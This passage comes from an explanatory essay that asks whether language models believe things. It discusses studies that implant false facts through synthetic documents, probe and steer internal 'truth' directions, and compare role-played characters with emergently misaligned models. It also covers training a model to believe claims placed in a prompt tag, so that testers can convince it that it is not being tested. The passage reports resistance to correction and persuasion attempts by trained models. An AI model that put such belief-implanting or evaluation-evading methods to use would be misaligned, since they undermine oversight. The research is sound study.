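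If the model only learned to repeat a sentence, the false temperature should have little effect on other tasks. Slocum and colleagues therefore asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules for a commercial bakery's kitchen, and roughly estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. For the estimate, the model has to consider how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

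After training on the documents, the model usually relied on the false claim in all these tasks. The researchers also tried altering the model's connections directly to replace one association with another, but this often gave the model only one consequence of the claim. Its state was then like Alice's belief about E = mc², which let her answer a quiz question but not solve a problem.

A model trained on many paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it applied the claim to other subjects much less. Two models can therefore give the same answer about cakes but infer different things from it, and this difference is what matters to an inferential-role theorist. The model trained on varied documents may not have worked out every conclusion itself, since some of the 40,000 documents may well have mentioned the safety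 rules for hotter ovens. This explanation is less plausible for the smart oven, because writing a program is very unlike continuing an article.

Another explanation is that the model is only pretending to believe the claim. When the researchers told an untrained model in the prompt that cakes bake at 450°F, it also used the claim in its code and estimates. To distinguish pretence from belief, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it really believed. They also asked it to find the mistakes in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The model that had only been told the claim often abandoned it, while the model trained on documents usually maintained it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

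The researchers also told an untrained model to pretend that the claim was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when they also told it to examine its reasoning. The trained model is therefore doing something different from a model asked to pretend. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't weaken the new beliefs either when the researchers tested another model, Qwen3-32B.

Resisting arguments is less clearly a sign of belief. Slocum and colleagues count the model's resistance as a sign of deep belief, and it is good evidence against pretence. But a person who had learned the wrong temperature ought to change their mind after four rounds of good arguments against it. A model that resisted every argument would do badly as a believer by Helton's standard, because it would not respond to evidence. It would also do badly by Brandom's, because it would keep a commitment to which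 it was no longer entitled.

Not every false claim took hold equally well.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result after training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held, though the untrained model often leaned the same way |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held |
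| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually held |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under challenge |

The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training was a fairly good predictor of the training's success. The training failed for the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law when it solved physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it could point out that the law was false.

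Stich could treat this like the case of Peter and the red lever. The report that the model believes in the inverse cube law is true if we want to explain its calculations and false if we want to know what it will accept as physics. An inferential-role theorist has to say that the state plays only part of the role of a belief, because the model relies on the law in one kind of task and on its denial in another, without detecting the conflict. People sometimes do this too, but we usually call them confused rather than say they firmly believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

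### How a probe works

A good enough pretender could pass all of these tests, and this is why researchers also look at what happens inside the model. Their main tool is the probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal activity. They feed the model many true and false statements, and for each one they record the activity of a layer at the last token. This gives a list of numbers, *h*. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

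σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, as in the formula for training a reward model,

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Finally they try the probe on statements that they didn't use to train it. The probe receives only the numbers and never the words.

A real layer produces thousands of numbers for each token. This example uses two, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0. The activity in the table is invented.

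| Statement | Activity *h* | *w* · *h* | Probe's estimate that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats are mammals | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Bats are birds | (−0.5, 1.0) | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Bats are not birds | (−0.8, 1.2) | −2.8 | 0.06 |

This probe is right about the first two statements and badly wrong about the third. It may be detecting whether "bats" is associated with the last word, which is a good guide to truth only in sentences without "not".

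In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activity. The probes were highly accurate on their own statements, none of which contained a negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann added negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they had trained the probes on some negated sentences about other subjects. Collin Burns and colleagues had looked for a pattern in the activity that gave consistent verdicts, so that a statement and its negation came out opposite, without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method also failed to generalise.

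Herrmann and Levinstein think probes have a more basic problem than negation. Training a probe requires statements whose truth nobody disputes, but such statements are usually also easy to check online and widely believed, so the probe could detect either of those properties instead of truth. Consistency doesn't rule out either possibility, because what most people believe about bats, for example, is also fairly consistent.

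Later probes did better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that used the twelfth layer of a small model, Llama-3-8B, to distinguish unambiguous lies from truths with 94 per cent accuracy. This is good evidence that information about truth is present in the middle of the network, before the model produces its next word. The result alone doesn't show that the model uses this information, which could have no effect on what the model does, like the screen in the head of Stich's man.

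Slocum and colleagues also probed the models they had trained. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the new false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods. But the probes gave similar results for models that had only been given the claims in a prompt, and those models often abandoned the claims under pressure. Such probes may therefore detect what a model is currently going along with rather than what it believes.

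A stricter test looked for any pattern that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They then trained a probe on all the subjects but one and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model doesn't necessarily reject a claim that the probe identifies as false. The probe may, for example, be detecting a trace left by the documents used to implant the claims, which contained more words for surprise than ordinary text does.

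### Changing the mark

Stich's surgeons could test whether the screen was idle by covering a line and checking whether the man's reasoning changed. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activity while it runs. In the invented example, subtracting (2, −1) from the activity for "Bats are mammals" gives (−0.5, 1.5), which lowers the probe's estimated probability that the statement is true from 0.92 to 0.08. If the mark is idle, the model's later output should not change to fit the new estimate.

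Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements. They trained probes on whole layers and on single attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. The models also met the requirement of use, because steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what they did. They met the requirement of uniformity when the training statements came from varied subjects, because the probes then found a direction that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads.

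The result on steering is the most important one for an inferential-role theorist, because it counts against the idea that the probes detect a by-product with no effect on the model's answers. It doesn't show exactly which property they detect. If a model marked statements as widely believed and used that mark to decide what to say, steering would also change its answers. To tell whether the probes detect what the model treats as true or what it treats as widely believed, we would need statements that the model has good evidence for but that most people deny.

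It also matters how far the change spreads. If changing the mark on "Bats are mammals" only switches the model's answer from "yes" to "no", the mark controls an answer. If the model also stops concluding that bats suckle their young, the mark begins to play the role of a belief about bats. Moderate coherence suggests that such connections exist but are patchy. Mendozza and Søgaard think their results are enough for belief on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism. On Stich's account, the results support a rough match in causal pattern, and whether that is enough depends on what we want to know.

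### Playing Darwin

Kripke's principle excludes actors because they aren't sincere, but language models play roles all the time. A chatbot told to answer as Charles Darwin would have in 1882 will assert that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether playing such a role changes what a model represents as true.

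The experiment used 10 historical figures and 5 general types of people from the past. For each, it used 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. A probe that responded only to falsehood should give both sets similar scores. On each probe's scale, the average false statement in its training data scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

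The researchers made models adopt these characters in several ways. The simplest was a prompt describing the character, and in tests the models answered every question about the character's identity in character. They also trained models on 300 questions answered in character. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of the character's voice and outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description, and then to describe itself as the character.

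For comparison, they included models with *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on many other subjects. These models had different falsehoods to defend, including denials of historical atrocities.

The researchers also tested how the models behaved. They inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

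| Training | Rise in the probe's score for the falsehoods | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model in the first row spoke like Darwin but seldom stood by Darwin's mistakes, and it often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Prompting alone changed the model's words far more than its internal marks. These are the clearest cases where what a model says differs from what it represents as true, and they show that fluent, consistent talk can be mere imitation. Ana can tell Carl that the chatbot believes in the aether if he wants to know what it will say next, but she should tell him it is only playing a part if he wants to know whether it will use the aether to solve a problem in optics.

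Backing down in response to "Many experts disagree" does not always indicate disbelief, however. Even when a claim was true and the character would have accepted it, the same model defended it only 65 per cent of the time, so it backed down on some claims that it presumably represented as true. The difference between 65 and 14 per cent is more informative than either figure alone. The rate was lowest, at 0.5 per cent, for false claims that the character would have rejected, so the role a model plays does have some effect on what it will defend.

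The probe is probably responding partly to how plausible a statement sounds or how often people have said such things. After training on 300 answers, the falsehoods that the characters would have believed scored 0.43, but training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must already have scored well above the average false statement. A claim about the aether, for example, sounds more plausible than most falsehoods, and many old books assert it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. Comparing scores for the same statements before and after training avoids some of this problem.

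They also checked whether the two kinds of evidence matched for individual statements. Models defended about 7 per cent of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it was in the expected direction for 14 of the 15 characters. We wouldn't expect this if the probe detected something with no bearing on what a model will defend.

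The model given more thorough character training is the hardest to describe. It defended its character's mistakes about as often as the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods, and it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Yet the probe's score for the mistakes rose less than half as much. A theorist who identifies beliefs by what they lead someone to say and conclude would say that this model has moved considerably towards believing in the aether, but one who looks for an internal mark of truth would say that it has moved only slightly. Stich's account allows both descriptions, in different conversations. This is either a strength of the account or a sign that it doesn't settle the question the experiment was meant to answer.

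The comparison with emergent misalignment is also complicated because that training altered the direction in the model's activity that best separates truth from falsehood, so the researchers had to train a new probe for the altered model. The rise was at least as large with the original probe, so the new probe is unlikely to have caused it.

### Training against the test

A model that believed whatever we wrote in its prompt would be useful. For example, testers could persuade it that it was not being tested. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in a special tag before each document. Then they wrote a new claim in the tag and watched how the model behaved.

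The researchers counted an answer as a sign of belief only if it relied on the claim and never mentioned the tag, even in the model's reasoning, because a model that writes "the provided facts state that cakes bake at 450°F" is following an instruction. On simple questions about new claims, the original model passed 9 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. When a user pushed back, however, the trained model kept to the claim less often than models trained on documents about that one claim.

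Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using a claim without mentioning its source. The model passed more often on several tests, but the result became harder to interpret. The test had been useful because the model mentioned the source spontaneously, which was a sign of how it regarded the claim. Once leaving the source out was rewarded, the model could learn to do so whether or not it believed the claim.

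They therefore looked for a sign that they hadn't trained the model to suppress. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates the activity in the middle of a network into the words it points towards, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent in the original model when the tag contained a false claim, but in the trained models they were about as rare as they were with true claims. This counts against the idea that the models privately rejected the claims while acting as if they were true, although a model could also act this way without marking a claim as true or false.

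For an inferential-role theorist, the strangest thing about this model is that it can acquire a belief with no support except the claim's presence in the tag. If someone deletes the claim, the model stops relying on it. In this respect the tag is like the screen in the version of Stich's story where the man reasons from it, except that his screen changed with what he saw, while the tag changes only when somebody edits it.
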